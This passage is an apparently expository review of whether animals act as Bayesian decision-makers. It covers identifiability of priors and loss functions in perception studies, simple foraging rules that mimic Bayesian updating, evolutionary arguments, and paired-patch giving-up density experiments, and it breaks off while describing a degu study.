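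The first hare's rule is admissible. Two or more noises have a likelihood ratio of 5 and one noise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the rule is best for any threshold between 1 and 5. If danger harms the hare three times as much as the meal benefits it, the rule is best for prior odds between 1/15 and 1/3. If the harm and benefit are equal, the rule is best for prior odds between 1/5 and 1. Whatever the ratio of harm to benefit, some range of priors makes the hare's choices consistent with Bayesian updating.

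Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* cites a version of the theorem by Thomas Ferguson that requires finitely many states and a closure condition that rules out an endless series of better and better rules with no best one. Without such conditions, some admissible rules are only limits of a sequence of Bayesian rules.

A Bayesian model that fits an animal's behaviour in one environment therefore shows little more than that the animal does not waste information in an obvious way. The theorem does not imply that the model's prior is accurate, or that the animal would behave differently if the environment changed. The tripling test is harder to pass because the animal's rules in the two environments must differ by a known factor.

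Some theorists go further and do away with separate goals. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) describes an agent that acts to avoid surprising states, meaning those that its kind rarely occupies. For a fish, being out of water is surprising. On this account, the fish stays in water because it expects to be there, without needing a reward. Its prior includes what most biologists would call its goal. This may be a workable way to describe behaviour, but such a prior reflects where the fish belongs as well as how the world is, so it can't be used to judge how well informed the fish is.

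### Agents that may be irrational

So far every animal has been competent, meaning that it chose the best action given its beliefs and its goal. If an observer cannot assume this, the problem is far worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyses the case where an AI system tries to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, but its argument applies to any agent.

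"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The paper assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and proves that even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour. This is because, for any behaviour, there is a possible planner that produces it regardless of what the agent wants.

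Preferring simple explanations does not rule out all such contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the hare may want nothing and act from fixed habit, or it may want only to do exactly what it does. A program for either explanation can be barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If a hare's behaviour fits wanting to live and choosing well, it fits equally well with wanting to die and always choosing the worst way to go about it.

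This result holds only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable computer languages, because a language can be designed to make any explanation short. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions, drawn from something other than the behaviour, about what the agent wants or how it reasons.

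Biologists can make such an assumption, because natural selection should have made animals seek food and avoid death. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of applying it to people, whose goal is certainly not to maximise reproduction. The assumption is safer for a wild hare in the kind of place where its ancestors lived. It rules out the hare that wants to die, but it does not fix how much worse a fox is than a missed meal, so all four hares in the first table remain possible.

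The tripling test also remains valid despite the argument if the claim is only that the hare behaves as if it were Bayesian. A planner that does not depend on what the hare wants could still produce a threshold that falls by two thirds when foxes become three times as common. The observer would then correctly describe the hare's behaviour in the two environments but misidentify its cause.

### Separating the prior from the loss function in perception

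Perception researchers have analysed the problem in more detail than ecologists have. In a typical experiment, a person briefly sees a tilted bar and then turns a knob to show its angle. A Bayesian model of this task has a prior over angles, a likelihood that reflects how noisy the person's vision is, and a loss function for errors in the reported angle.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, showed how freely changes in these components can offset each other. The person's best estimate depends on the prior, the likelihood and the loss multiplied together. Multiplying each of the three by a different function of the true angle therefore leaves the best estimate unchanged if the functions cancel out. Other parts of a model can also be hard to separate. When Acerbi and colleagues simulated a task in which people reproduce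 a time interval, the fits did not reliably distinguish noise in the senses from noise in the movement of the hand. They list several ways to narrow the possibilities, such as assuming a particular kind of sensory noise, rewarding people so that they adopt a known loss function, or measuring one component in a separate experiment. In their simulations of speed perception, the fitted priors were fairly reliable.

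Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, went on to prove when the components can be recovered and when they cannot. In their model, the brain turns a stimulus θ, such as the angle of the bar, into an internal signal

m = F(θ) + noise

where the noise follows a normal distribution. Where F is steep, a small change in the angle produces a large change in the signal, so the person can tell similar angles apart. Hahn and colleagues measure this precision by the Fisher information, J(θ), which is the square of the slope of F divided by the variance of the noise. The observer combines the signal with a prior and reports the estimate that minimises the average loss, where the loss is the size of the error raised to some power p. If p is 1, an error twice as large is twice as bad. If p is 2, it is four times as bad, and if p is 8, it is 256 times as bad.

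The precision turns out to be easy to recover. The more the answers to two similar angles overlap, the less precisely the person sees them, and this is true for any of these loss functions. If the researcher also knows the loss function, the prior can be worked out from the person's average errors. For squared error (p = 2) and low noise, the average error at each angle is

bias(θ) = [1/J(θ)] × slope of log prior + slope of 1/J(θ)

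The researcher can measure everything here except the prior, and can therefore solve for it.

If the loss function is unknown, this no longer works. Hahn and colleagues prove that when noise is low and the same on all trials, a model with one prior and power p predicts the same answers as a model with power q and the prior

new prior(θ) ∝ old prior(θ) × J(θ)^((q − p)/4)

For an observer who reports the most probable angle, the power in this formula is −1. Suppose that the true prior is flat, the true loss is squared error, and J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. Three wrong models will then fit as well as the true one, but each will lead to a different conclusion about the prior. Assuming a power of 4 implies that the person expects vertical bars twice as often as diagonal ones, and assuming a power of 8 implies eight times as often. Assuming that the person reports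 the most probable angle implies that they expect vertical bars only about a third as often as diagonal ones.

The trade-off occurs because precision varies between angles. Where precision is changing, the person's uncertainty is lopsided, stretching further towards the angles they see less well. A loss function that punishes large errors heavily shifts the estimate in that direction, and a prior that favours the well-seen angles can shift it back by the same amount. If precision were the same at every angle, J would be constant, and the researcher could recover the prior without knowing the loss function.

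Hahn and colleagues then prove that the ambiguity usually disappears if the experiment includes at least two levels of noise. An experimenter can vary the noise by showing the bar for different lengths of time, without knowing how much noise each duration causes. Models that make the same predictions at one low level of noise usually make different predictions about how the person's errors will change as the noise increases. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, even 40,000 trials at a single level were not always enough to identify the loss function, and going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

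They also reanalysed an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues in which people saw bars for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, but the difference could be more than 20 when the same number of trials was split between two very different durations. The full data set favoured a nearly flat prior and a loss function that raises the error to a high power, such as 8. Most earlier researchers had assumed squared error, which would have given them a different prior.

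Some models remain ambiguous however many noise levels are tested. Hahn and colleagues prove that these are vanishingly rare among all possible models, but one of them is often used for judgements of time. It combines Weber's law with a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference someone can detect grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. When Hahn and colleagues fitted people's reproductions of time intervals, every loss function they tried did equally well, and simulating four levels of noise did not help. In another simulation, they resolved the ambiguity by first exposing the observer to intervals that clustered around two different values, which changed the prior. Nobody has yet tried this in a real experiment. The ambiguity matters for research on animals because Weber's law is also a common description of how animals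 judge time, which a forager has to do when deciding how long to wait for food.

### Why the result does not carry over to foraging

Ecologists can't separate the hare's beliefs from its goals just by varying the quality of the evidence. Suppose that wind makes it harder to hear the fox. The hare will less often hear anything with a likelihood ratio above 3, so it will leave less often, but it should still leave at the same likelihood ratio. The same is true of the other three hares in the table. With only two states and two actions, the prior and the stakes affect the decision only through their product, however good or bad the evidence is.

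The proofs by Hahn and colleagues concern a different kind of task, in which a person estimates an unknown that can take any value on a continuous scale. They say their framework does not apply to models in which the unknown falls into separate categories, such as poor, medium and rich patches. They extend the approach to choices between two stimuli, where two or three noise levels are enough in theory, but their early simulations suggest that such experiments may need more trials. That could be a problem in the field, where an ecologist may see a wild animal leave only a few dozen patches.

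Another difficulty is that Hahn and colleagues assume a symmetric loss function, in which an overestimate is as bad as an underestimate of the same size. A forager that overestimates danger misses a meal, but one that underestimates it may die. They leave asymmetric losses to future work, although *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* notes that researchers have already proposed them for people. The proofs also assume that noise is low and normally distributed, but a forager that has checked five spots in a patch has much cruder evidence.

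Hahn and colleagues assume that the observer is Bayesian and try to determine which Bayesian model describes it. They suggest that researchers check this assumption by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing the simulated errors with the observed ones. This check can reveal a poor model, but the complete class theorem implies that a good match would not prove that the animal updates its beliefs.

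A more direct solution is to measure the goal separately, in choices where belief hardly matters. *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control* (Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2004) did this with five people who held the handle of a robot. On each trial, the robot pushed a person's hand twice, with pushes that differed in strength and duration. The person then chose which push to feel again, having been told to pick the one that took less effort. Because they had just felt both pushes, they had little uncertainty about them. Körding and colleagues could therefore find pairs of pushes that a person disliked equally and use them to map the loss function.

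The maps were similar from person to person, but no simple formula fitted them. For pushes longer than about half a second, people were as willing to accept a stronger, longer push as a weaker, shorter one, probably because long pushes built up slowly and gave them time to brace. An experimenter who assumed that people minimise force multiplied by time would therefore have been wrong. Körding and colleagues had to make one assumption themselves, that feeling a push twice is twice as bad as feeling it once.

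If someone could measure the hare's stakes, as researchers have tried to measure foragers' currencies, only one row of the first table would remain possible. A hare with a threshold of 3 and a C/B of 3 must have prior odds of 1/9. The measurement would have to reflect the hare's state in the clearing, since a hungrier hare would have different stakes.

### Switching between equivalent pairs

Different priors and costs can lead to the same behaviour, which makes beliefs harder to measure. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used this ambiguity to test for Bayesian integration. In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost function that have the same best policy.

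Sohn and Jazayeri wanted to distinguish two ways a person might come to behave like a Bayesian. The person might learn how often each situation occurs and how heavily each error is penalised, and then combine the two. Or the person might adjust a policy by trial and error until it works well, without learning either. Both can lead to the same behaviour in a stable environment, but people who learned in different ways may respond differently when the experimenter switches from one pair of frequencies and penalties to its metamer.

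For example, suppose the hare has adapted to prior odds of 1/9 and a C/B of 3, and then foxes become more common but less deadly, so that the odds are 1/3 and C/B is 1. The best threshold is 3 both before and after the change. If the hare learns the odds and C/B separately and learns the new odds first, it will for a time combine odds of 1/3 with a C/B of 3, and its threshold will drop to 1. If it learns the new C/B first, it will combine odds of 1/9 with a C/B of 1, and its threshold will rise to 9. It should return to 3 once it has learned both. A hare that learned its threshold by trial and error has no need to change it, because 3 is still the best threshold.

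The signs are not perfectly clear. A hare that learned about the odds and the cost at matching speeds would not deviate. And a hare that relied on trial and error might deviate because it noticed that its meals had become more or less rewarding on average and started trying new thresholds. An experimenter can partly address the second problem by checking whether the deviation goes in the direction that partial learning predicts.

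Sohn and Jazayeri used the method with people on two tasks that researchers had previously explained with Bayesian theory. In the first, people reproduced a time interval. In the second, a visuomotor rotation task, they had to correct their movements when the visual feedback was rotated away from the true direction of the hand. The switches supported the view that people use a prior and a cost function when they reproduce time intervals, but not when they correct rotated movements. A Bayesian model can therefore describe behaviour well even when it is wrong about the underlying process.

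No one appears to have published a prior–cost metamer test with animals. The closest work is *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, in which Sohn, Narain and Jazayeri had monkeys reproduce time intervals and studied how the animals' learned priors affected brain activity. It shows that monkeys can do one of the two tasks, but it does not involve a switch between metamers. In *Metamers and Mixtures*, Haefner (2025) uses the word "metamer" for a different problem, testing Bayesian models against neural recordings.

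Building a metamer for an animal would be difficult because the experimenter has to offset the change in the prior exactly, by changing the cost as the animal itself values it. Suppose the danger is a puff of air, and the experimenter weakens it to make it a third as unpleasant. If the animal finds it half as unpleasant instead, the best threshold will move from 3 to 2, and an animal that learns by trial and error will have a good reason to change its behaviour. Rewarding correct choices with different amounts of food would put everything on one scale, but the pigeons that preferred a single early reward to a larger total of food show that animals may not value those amounts as the experimenter expects. The experimenter could instead train the animal beforehand on the second pair of prior and cost alone, and check that it settles on the same threshold as it does with the first.

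## Simple rules that can look Bayesian

A hare that finds its threshold by trial and error can behave like a Bayesian without tracking probabilities. Biologists have proposed several other simple rules that could do the same. Some match the Bayesian prediction exactly in the environment where the animal learned or evolved them, and others come so close that the difference would be hard to measure. To tell a rule from Bayesian updating, an experimenter has to find a situation where the two lead to different behaviour.

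### Learning from stubborn nuts

The squirrel that McNamara and colleagues describe is the clearest case of an exact match. It never needs to know that three quarters of its nuts take one minute on average and the rest take five. It needs to learn only the share of nuts still uncracked after t minutes, which is

f(t) = ¾e^(−t) + ¼e^(−0.2t)

Suppose the squirrel can drop a nut and needs one minute to find another. It does best by dropping any nut it hasn't opened after about 3.1 minutes, which raises its yield from 20 nuts an hour to nearly 22. A Bayesian squirrel would drop the nut at the same moment, when the probability that it is hard reaches 80%. A squirrel that had learned by trial and error to give up after about three minutes would behave almost exactly like the Bayesian one.

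To expose the habit, an experimenter could keep the usual nuts and occasionally add a marked one from a batch in which half are hard. A Bayesian that knew the make-up of the batch should drop a marked nut after only 1.7 minutes, while a squirrel with a single learned habit would keep trying for the usual 3.1. The squirrel could eventually learn a second habit for marked nuts, so the experimenter would have to look at how quickly it adjusted. Making half of all the nuts hard would not work, because the best time to drop a nut would only fall from 3.1 minutes to 2.95. Each nut would be more likely to be hard, but so would the next one, so the squirrel would gain less by moving on.

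### A threshold that falls with time

In the mating model from earlier, a female inspects males one by one, cannot return to a male she has rejected, and does not know how good this year's males are. The best rule takes account of every male she has seen. But McNamara and colleagues report that she can do very well just by lowering her standards over time, whatever the males are like. In a poor year she rejects the first few males, then accepts one she would have refused earlier. She seems to have learned that the year is poor, although she would have lowered her standards by the same amount in any year.

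To test whether a female has learned anything, an experimenter could show two females the same number of unacceptable males but make one set worse than the other. Suppose the average male has a quality of 10 in a typical year, and a Bayesian female gives her own observations a weight of one half after four males. A female whose four males averaged 8 should estimate this year's average at 9, while one whose males averaged 4 should estimate it at 7. A fifth male of quality 8 is then below the first female's estimate and above the second's, so the second should be more willing to accept him. Females whose standards depend only on time would be equally willing to accept him.

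Real females adjust their standards to the males they have already met, according to a review by Jennions and Petrie that McNamara and colleagues cite. This is evidence against a rule based on time alone, but it doesn't show that females give each male the weight that Bayes' theorem prescribes.

### Counting and timing in a patch

Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, mention two simple patch-leaving rules that biologists have described in insects. Some bumblebees appear to leave a patch after two disappointing flowers, as if they remembered only their last few visits. Some caddis fly larvae spend the same amount of time in each patch, whatever they catch there.

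Rules like these can work very well. In the woodpecker trees described earlier, a bird that leaves if the first three holes are empty, and otherwise searches all 24, averages 0.295 seeds per unit of time, about 97% of the 0.303 that the best possible rule yields. The two rules differ more in behaviour than in yield. After finding nine seeds in ten holes, for example, a bird following the best rule would leave, but one following the simple rule would search the other fourteen holes.

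Counting can even be the best strategy for an agent that must decide when to act on unreliable signals. In the model in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, an agent that already knows which context it is in does best by waiting for a certain number of "go" signals in a row. It needs a more elaborate strategy only if it must also work out the context.

A fixed giving-up time is harder to tell from Bayesian updating, because each find restarts the clock, which keeps the forager longer in rich patches. For the squirrel a fixed time is optimal, since a nut holds only one reward and there are no earlier finds to consider. McNamara and colleagues' account of the Bayesian models suggests a test for patches with several items. If the patches differ only in how many items they hold, and a forager finds each item at random, its posterior depends only on its prior, the number of items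 found and the total time spent searching. Suppose two birds have each found four items in ten minutes, but one found its last item just now and the other five minutes ago. Bayesian birds with the same prior should be equally ready to leave, but if they were using a giving-up time of four minutes, the second would already have left.

### Running averages

Another family of rules keeps a running estimate of how rewarding something is and corrects it after each experience:

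new estimate = old estimate + β × (reward − old estimate)

Here β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Biologists call this rule a linear operator, and it comes from a learning model that Bush and Mosteller published in 1951. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists use to model conditioning, has the same form, except that when several cues appear together the animal compares the reward with the sum of their estimates. An animal that uses such a rule needs to remember only one number for each cue.

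A Bayesian estimate can take almost the same form. The female in the mating model also corrects her estimate by a fraction of the difference between the latest male and what she expected. With the variances used earlier, that fraction is 1/5 for the first male, 1/6 for the second and 1/20 for the sixteenth. It shrinks because her estimate rests on more evidence with each male. A linear operator with β = 1/5 would match her estimate after one male, but would then give each new male too much weight.

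The order of events can therefore distinguish the two. Suppose an animal starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of food, then searches four times and finds food twice. If it follows the linear operator rule with β = 1/5, its estimate ends at 0.44 if the finds came first and at 0.56 if they came last. A Bayesian that knows the chance is constant should end with the same estimate either way. But a Bayesian that expects conditions to drift should also give more weight to recent events. If the drift is steady, the fraction by which it corrects its estimate eventually stops shrinking, and it behaves like a linear operator, so the test works only with animals that have good reason to expect stable conditions.

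A running average also doesn't record how much patches vary. In the earlier example of patches with 40 spots, a first find should encourage a Bayesian if patches differ and discourage it if they all hold six items, although the average is almost the same. An animal that tracked only the average would respond the same way in both cases. Valone describes experiments with hummingbirds and bumblebees that changed how much patches varied but kept the average constant. Such experiments can rule out that an animal tracks only the average, but not that it has learned from experience what usually follows a first find, as the squirrel learns about stubborn nuts.

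### Approximations in courting flies

Lange and Dukas wanted to know how much an animal loses by approximating. In *Bayesian approximations and extensions* (2009), they simulated male fruit flies deciding which females to court. A more attractive female is more likely to accept, but the male can find out whether she will only by courting her. He therefore needs a threshold of attractiveness below which he does not court.

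The full Bayesian threshold depends on the average attractiveness of the females who accept and of those who refuse, and even in a simplified version of the problem its formula fills several lines. The simplest approximation that still involves learning is linear. After courting a female, the male corrects his threshold by

new threshold = old threshold + b × (her attractiveness − average for females who responded as she did)

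where b takes one value after an acceptance and another after a refusal. If he does not court her, he leaves the threshold alone.

Lange and Dukas simulated 10,000 flies for each strategy and gave each fly 600 minutes. Searching for a female took one minute, courting her took another and mating took 20. The researchers varied how well the flies remembered earlier females and how much the flies knew innately about the female population. For most combinations, the linear rule and the full Bayesian calculation did equally well, with nearly three matings per fly. When the flies had little innate knowledge, the linear rule did better.

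On average, no rule can beat a Bayesian with the correct prior. The simulated "Bayesian" flies, however, calculated their threshold exactly but from averages they had estimated from a few females. Lange and Dukas think the linear rule did better because it recovered more easily from misleading information.

In this model, even the best learners gained only 3% to 4% over flies that never changed their threshold. Lange and Dukas also point out that the ideal threshold was easy to approximate because it varied little over the relevant range, which may not be true of other problems. They conclude that experiments testing Bayesian predictions cannot easily show whether an animal does the full calculation or a simpler one.

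### Body fat as a memory

An animal may not need to remember its meals. Its energy reserves depend on how plentiful food has been, so they provide a rough record of recent conditions. Higginson and colleagues tested how well an animal could do with this record alone.

The modelled animal is something like a small bird trying to survive a winter of 2,000 time steps, each about an hour long. Food is either plentiful or scarce, and conditions switch at random. In the standard version, each period lasts 100 hours on average, and a bird that forages as hard as it can has a 70% chance of finding food each hour when food is plentiful and a 30% chance when it is scarce. Foraging harder brings in more food but exposes the bird to predators, and a fat bird is easier to catch. The bird dies if it runs out of reserves or a predator catches it.

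The Bayesian bird keeps an estimate, ρ, of the probability that conditions are good. If it finds food, it revises the estimate to

ρ × 0.7 / [ρ × 0.7 + (1 − ρ) × 0.3]

and then allows for a 1% chance that conditions have just changed. From an estimate of 50%, one find takes it to 70%, or 69.6% after the allowance. It then decides how hard to forage from this estimate and its reserves. The reserve-based bird has only its reserves to go on. Higginson and colleagues calculated the best strategy for each bird, and for comparison they added a bird that always knew the true conditions and two that made no attempt to track them.

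In the standard version, the Bayesian bird's chance of survival was only 0.04% higher than the reserve-based bird's. The difference stayed below 1% in most of the conditions tested. Knowing the current conditions matters most when they change slowly, but reserves then have time to adjust and become a good guide. The reserve-based bird did clearly worse when periods lasted only about 20 hours and food differed greatly between good and bad periods, because it was still fat when conditions turned bad and reacted too late. When periods were even shorter, the Bayesian bird could not learn fast enough either.

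Higginson and colleagues also put birds into environments that changed faster or slower than the rate their strategies suited. The reserve-based bird could do better than the Bayesian when conditions changed much more slowly, while the Bayesian did better when they changed much faster. In some cases both survived better than the bird that always knew the current conditions, because that bird still had the wrong expectations about the future.

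Whether selection would favour the Bayesian bird depends on how much of a burden its extra brain power is. No one can yet measure this, so Higginson and colleagues assumed a value. When they made the burden of Bayesian learning twice that of relying on reserves, Bayesian learning was worth having mainly where conditions changed fairly quickly and greatly, and sometimes where changes were small and rare.

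The reserve-based bird is still Bayesian in a sense. Its strategy suits the probability that conditions are good, given how fat it is, so it makes the best use of a single piece of evidence. Whether real animals also use their memory of what they found is an open question. Comparing fat birds with thin ones would not settle it, because reserves affect how much a bird needs food as well as what it has reason to believe about conditions. A bird that used its memory should therefore also forage differently when it is thin.

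Comparing birds with equal reserves but different recent luck is more useful. A bird that relies only on its reserves would behave the same in both cases, while a Bayesian bird should respond to the luck. Higginson and colleagues suggest separating the two by manipulating hormones that help regulate feeding, such as ghrelin and leptin, independently of the animal's foraging experience. Valone wants researchers to test Bayesian models against the reserve-based model and linear operators. Some researchers have already compared several rules on the same data, including six leaving rules in red knots and rival models of choice in mice.

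### Can animals do the calculations?

Sceptics' more basic objection is that animals lack the capacity to be Bayesian. Budaev, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* that a Bayesian animal would have to represent probabilities, gather evidence about each option and combine it all while the world keeps changing. They note that even people struggle with probabilities.

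Budaev and colleagues are mainly concerned that the work required for Bayesian reasoning grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. If ten features of a place can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible states to consider. With thirty features, there are more than a billion. They conclude that animals must ignore most of the available information and rely on approximations and special-purpose rules, though they accept that animals can reason in a Bayesian way in some circumstances.

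The usual reply is that an animal can behave as if it were Bayesian without doing any such calculation, as the squirrel does. Valone adds that people do badly mostly when researchers describe the probabilities in words or pictures. They do better when they learn the probabilities from repeated experience, as an animal would.

This reply works for the squirrel because the squirrel's decision depends on one quantity, the time spent so far. In a patch with several items, the animal would have to learn what to do for each combination of time and number of finds. If the best choice also depends on hunger, the weather and signs of predators, there are soon more combinations than any animal could experience. Budaev and colleagues make a similar point about stored responses, citing a textbook example in which a table of responses for a fairly simple task would need more entries than there are atoms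 in the observable universe. They think fixed rules are feasible for situations that recur in much the same form, such as a fish's startled escape from an attack. If they are right, as-if Bayesian behaviour should be common in narrow, familiar decisions and should fail when an animal has to combine many kinds of evidence in a way that is new to it and its ancestors.

A related problem is how loosely to apply the label "Bayesian". Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that Bayesian models of cognition cannot show that people are rational in the Bayesian sense, because the models rely on approximations. Biologists who say only that an animal behaves as if it were Bayesian are making a weaker claim. But the more error they allow in the approximation, the more rules will qualify, including most of those described here.

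### The evolutionary argument

Natural selection might still favour Bayesian behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Okasha (2013) sets out the argument in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, using the example of an animal that forages among snakes and leopards. The table shows how many offspring the animal gains from each action.

| Action | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
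|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, the animal should stay put, which gives it an average of 5 offspring. Suppose it gets an alarm signal whenever a predator is present, but the signal does not show which kind. An animal that ignores the alarm still averages 5. A cautious animal flees at every alarm because fleeing guarantees at least one offspring, and it averages 5.67. A Bayesian animal infers from the alarm that the predator is a snake with probability 2/3 and a leopard with probability 1/3. Climbing then yields 2.67 offspring on average and fleeing 1.33, so it climbs, and it averages 6.33 overall.

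Okasha proves that no other policy can do better, for any finite number of states, signals and actions. A policy's average payoff is

sum over signals of P(signal) × average payoff of the chosen action, given that signal

Each signal contributes its own term, and the animal can change what it does after one signal without affecting the other terms. The best policy must therefore specify the best action after every signal, given the probabilities from Bayes' theorem.

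The proof does not show that the animal calculates anything. An animal born with the habit of climbing at every alarm would do just as well. Okasha accepts this, and also that evolution does not always produce the best possible behaviour. But if leopards became twice as common as snakes, fleeing at an alarm would be worth 1.67 and climbing 1.33. A Bayesian that had learned about the change should start to flee, while an animal with the fixed habit would go on climbing. The proof also leaves out the drawbacks of a better brain, which could outweigh gains as small as those in the simulations of flies and birds.

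Okasha's argument also assumes that selection favours whatever produces the most offspring on average. This holds in a large population if each animal faces its own risk, as when one meets a snake and another does not. It can fail when the whole population shares a risk, such as a harsh winter. Suppose mild and harsh winters are equally common. Animals of one type leave 3 offspring each after a mild winter and 0.5 after a harsh one, an average of 1.75. Animals of a second type always leave 1.5. Over one mild and one harsh winter, the first type multiplies by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the second by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the second type takes over despite its lower average.

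In such cases, selection favours animals that act as if bad winters were more likely than they are. Grafen and Curry have pointed out that an animal with accurate probabilities would behave the same way if it valued its offspring as a share of the whole population's, since each one counts for more in a year when few others survive. As with the bird storing seeds for a cold night, either a higher probability or a higher value could explain the behaviour. A bird that prepares for more harsh winters than come may therefore still have accurate probabilities and be well adapted.

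## What foragers leave behind in food patches

The amount of food an animal leaves in a patch depends on both its beliefs and its goals. Valone and Brown (1989), in *Measuring Patch Assessment Abilities of Desert Granivores*, developed a test that holds the goals nearly constant. They compared patches that lay close together and differed only in how much food they held at the start. Searching either patch is equally tiring and dangerous, so an animal should leave each one when its return has fallen to the same level. If it doesn't, it probably misjudged at least one of them.

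### Two trays side by side

An experimenter can hide 12 grams of seed in one tray of sand and 8 grams in another, let an animal forage in both, and then sieve the sand to measure how much seed is left in each tray, called the giving-up density (GUD). If the animal searches at random within a tray, equal GUDs mean that it left both trays at the same rate of return.

Valone and Brown worked out what four kinds of forager would leave behind. An omniscient, or prescient, forager knows how much food each tray holds and searches both until the same amount is left, say 2 grams. A fixed-time forager cannot tell the trays apart and spends equally long in each. If it searches at random, it removes the same share of the food from both, so a forager that takes three quarters leaves 3 grams in the rich tray and 2 in the poor one.

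An assessor uses only what it has found in the current tray. It leaves when its average intake rate since arriving falls to a set level. In a rich tray, the food it finds early keeps that average high long after food has become scarce, so it stays too long. If it leaves 1.6 grams uneaten in the 8-gram tray, it will leave only 0.7 grams in the 12-gram one.

A Bayesian forager takes a larger share of the food in a rich tray than in a poor one, but still leaves more food in the rich tray.

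| Forager | Takes a larger share of the rich tray? | Tray with more food left | Example: grams left in rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | Yes | Neither | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Fixed-time | No | Rich | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| Assessor | Yes | Poor | 0.7 and 1.6 |
| Bayesian | Yes | Rich | 2.3 and 1.8 |

The Bayesian's figures depend on its prior, and the ones in the table are only one possibility.

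### Why a Bayesian underuses rich patches

In Valone's explanation of the Bayesian pattern, the animal arrives expecting an average patch, so its estimate starts too low if the patch is rich and too high if it is poor. Searching makes the estimate more accurate, but the animal usually leaves before fully correcting it. It therefore gives up on rich patches too early and on poor ones too late.

In an example from *Bayesian foraging with only two patch types* (Olsson, 2006), half the patches hold 10 items and half hold 20. The forager needs a return equal to what a patch with seven remaining items would give. Suppose it has found seven items after searching long enough to have an even chance of finding any given item in the patch.

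Each find makes a rich patch more likely. The first doubles the odds, because a rich patch has 20 items to find and a poor one has 10. The second multiplies them by 19/9, and seven finds together multiply them by 646. But if the patch is rich, the forager has also missed ten more items than it would have in a poor patch, and the chance of missing all ten is 1 in 1,024. The odds that the patch is rich are therefore 646 to 1,024, a probability of about 39%. Three items remain with probability 61% and 13 with probability 39%, so the forager should expect 6.9 on average.

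Olsson's forager leaves at about this point. An all-knowing forager would have taken four fewer items from a poor patch and six more from a rich one.

Olsson and Brown (2006), in *The foraging benefits of information and the penalty of ignorance*, point out that the forager has made no mistake by its own standard. The patches it leaves after this much searching and this many finds still hold about seven items on average. The errors appear only when an observer sorts the patches by their starting contents, which the forager could not see.

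### Nine species

Valone's review lists nine species that ate a larger share of the food in rich patches than in poor ones, but still left more food behind in the rich patches. Four are birds (the red knot, Inca dove, common crane and lesser spotted woodpecker) and five are mammals (Merriam's kangaroo rat, the Arizona pocket mouse, round-tailed ground squirrel, degu and chimpanzee). The species belong to six orders, and several have fairly small brains, so the pattern is not limited to animals known for their intelligence.

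The original results for the desert species are more mixed. Valone and Brown found that kangaroo rats sometimes matched the all-knowing pattern and sometimes the Bayesian one. Pocket mice and ground squirrels matched either the Bayesian or the fixed-time pattern. Gambel's quail matched only the fixed-time pattern.

Valone and Brown saw the fixed-time pattern most often when the patches held similar amounts of food. An animal loses little by treating such patches alike, and the strategies are also harder to tell apart. If the trays start with 10.5 and 9.5 grams, a fixed-time forager leaves only about 10% more in the rich tray than in the poor one.

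Valone's 1990 dissertation on the same question, *Information and exploitation*, reports that pocket mice and ground squirrels were Bayesian when patches varied a lot but relied only on information from the current patch when patches varied little. Kangaroo rats appeared to be Bayesian in both settings, though the 1989 paper had classed some of their behaviour as all-knowing. Quail and mourning doves were not Bayesian in either setting.

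The quail and mourning doves are not among the nine species, because the review set out to collect evidence that animals might be Bayesian. Valone says it is not meant as a critical review or an explicit test. The nine species therefore show that the pattern is widespread, but not how often researchers have looked for it without finding it.

Some birds do better when they have advance information about patches. Inca doves learned where the good patches were if the locations stayed the same, and used this knowledge before they started to search. Kohlmann and Risenhoover (1998) found in *Effects of resource distribution, patch spacing, and preharvest information on foraging decisions* that northern bobwhites, a kind of quail, could concentrate on rich patches when they had advance information and the patches fell into two distinct classes.

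### Three weeks with the same two trays

In most paired-patch experiments, the rich patch changes place at random, so the animal has to judge each patch afresh. In the degu experiment mentioned earlier, Vásquez Salfate, Grossi and Márquez (*On the value of information*, 2006) kept the rich patch in the same place to see whether the animals would change strategy as they learned.

Researchers caught 24 wild degus and tested each one alone for 21 days. Every day, one tray started with 12 grams of food and the other with 8, each mixed into the same amount of sand. The degu could forage for four to five hours, then the researchers measured what was left and refilled the trays to their original levels.

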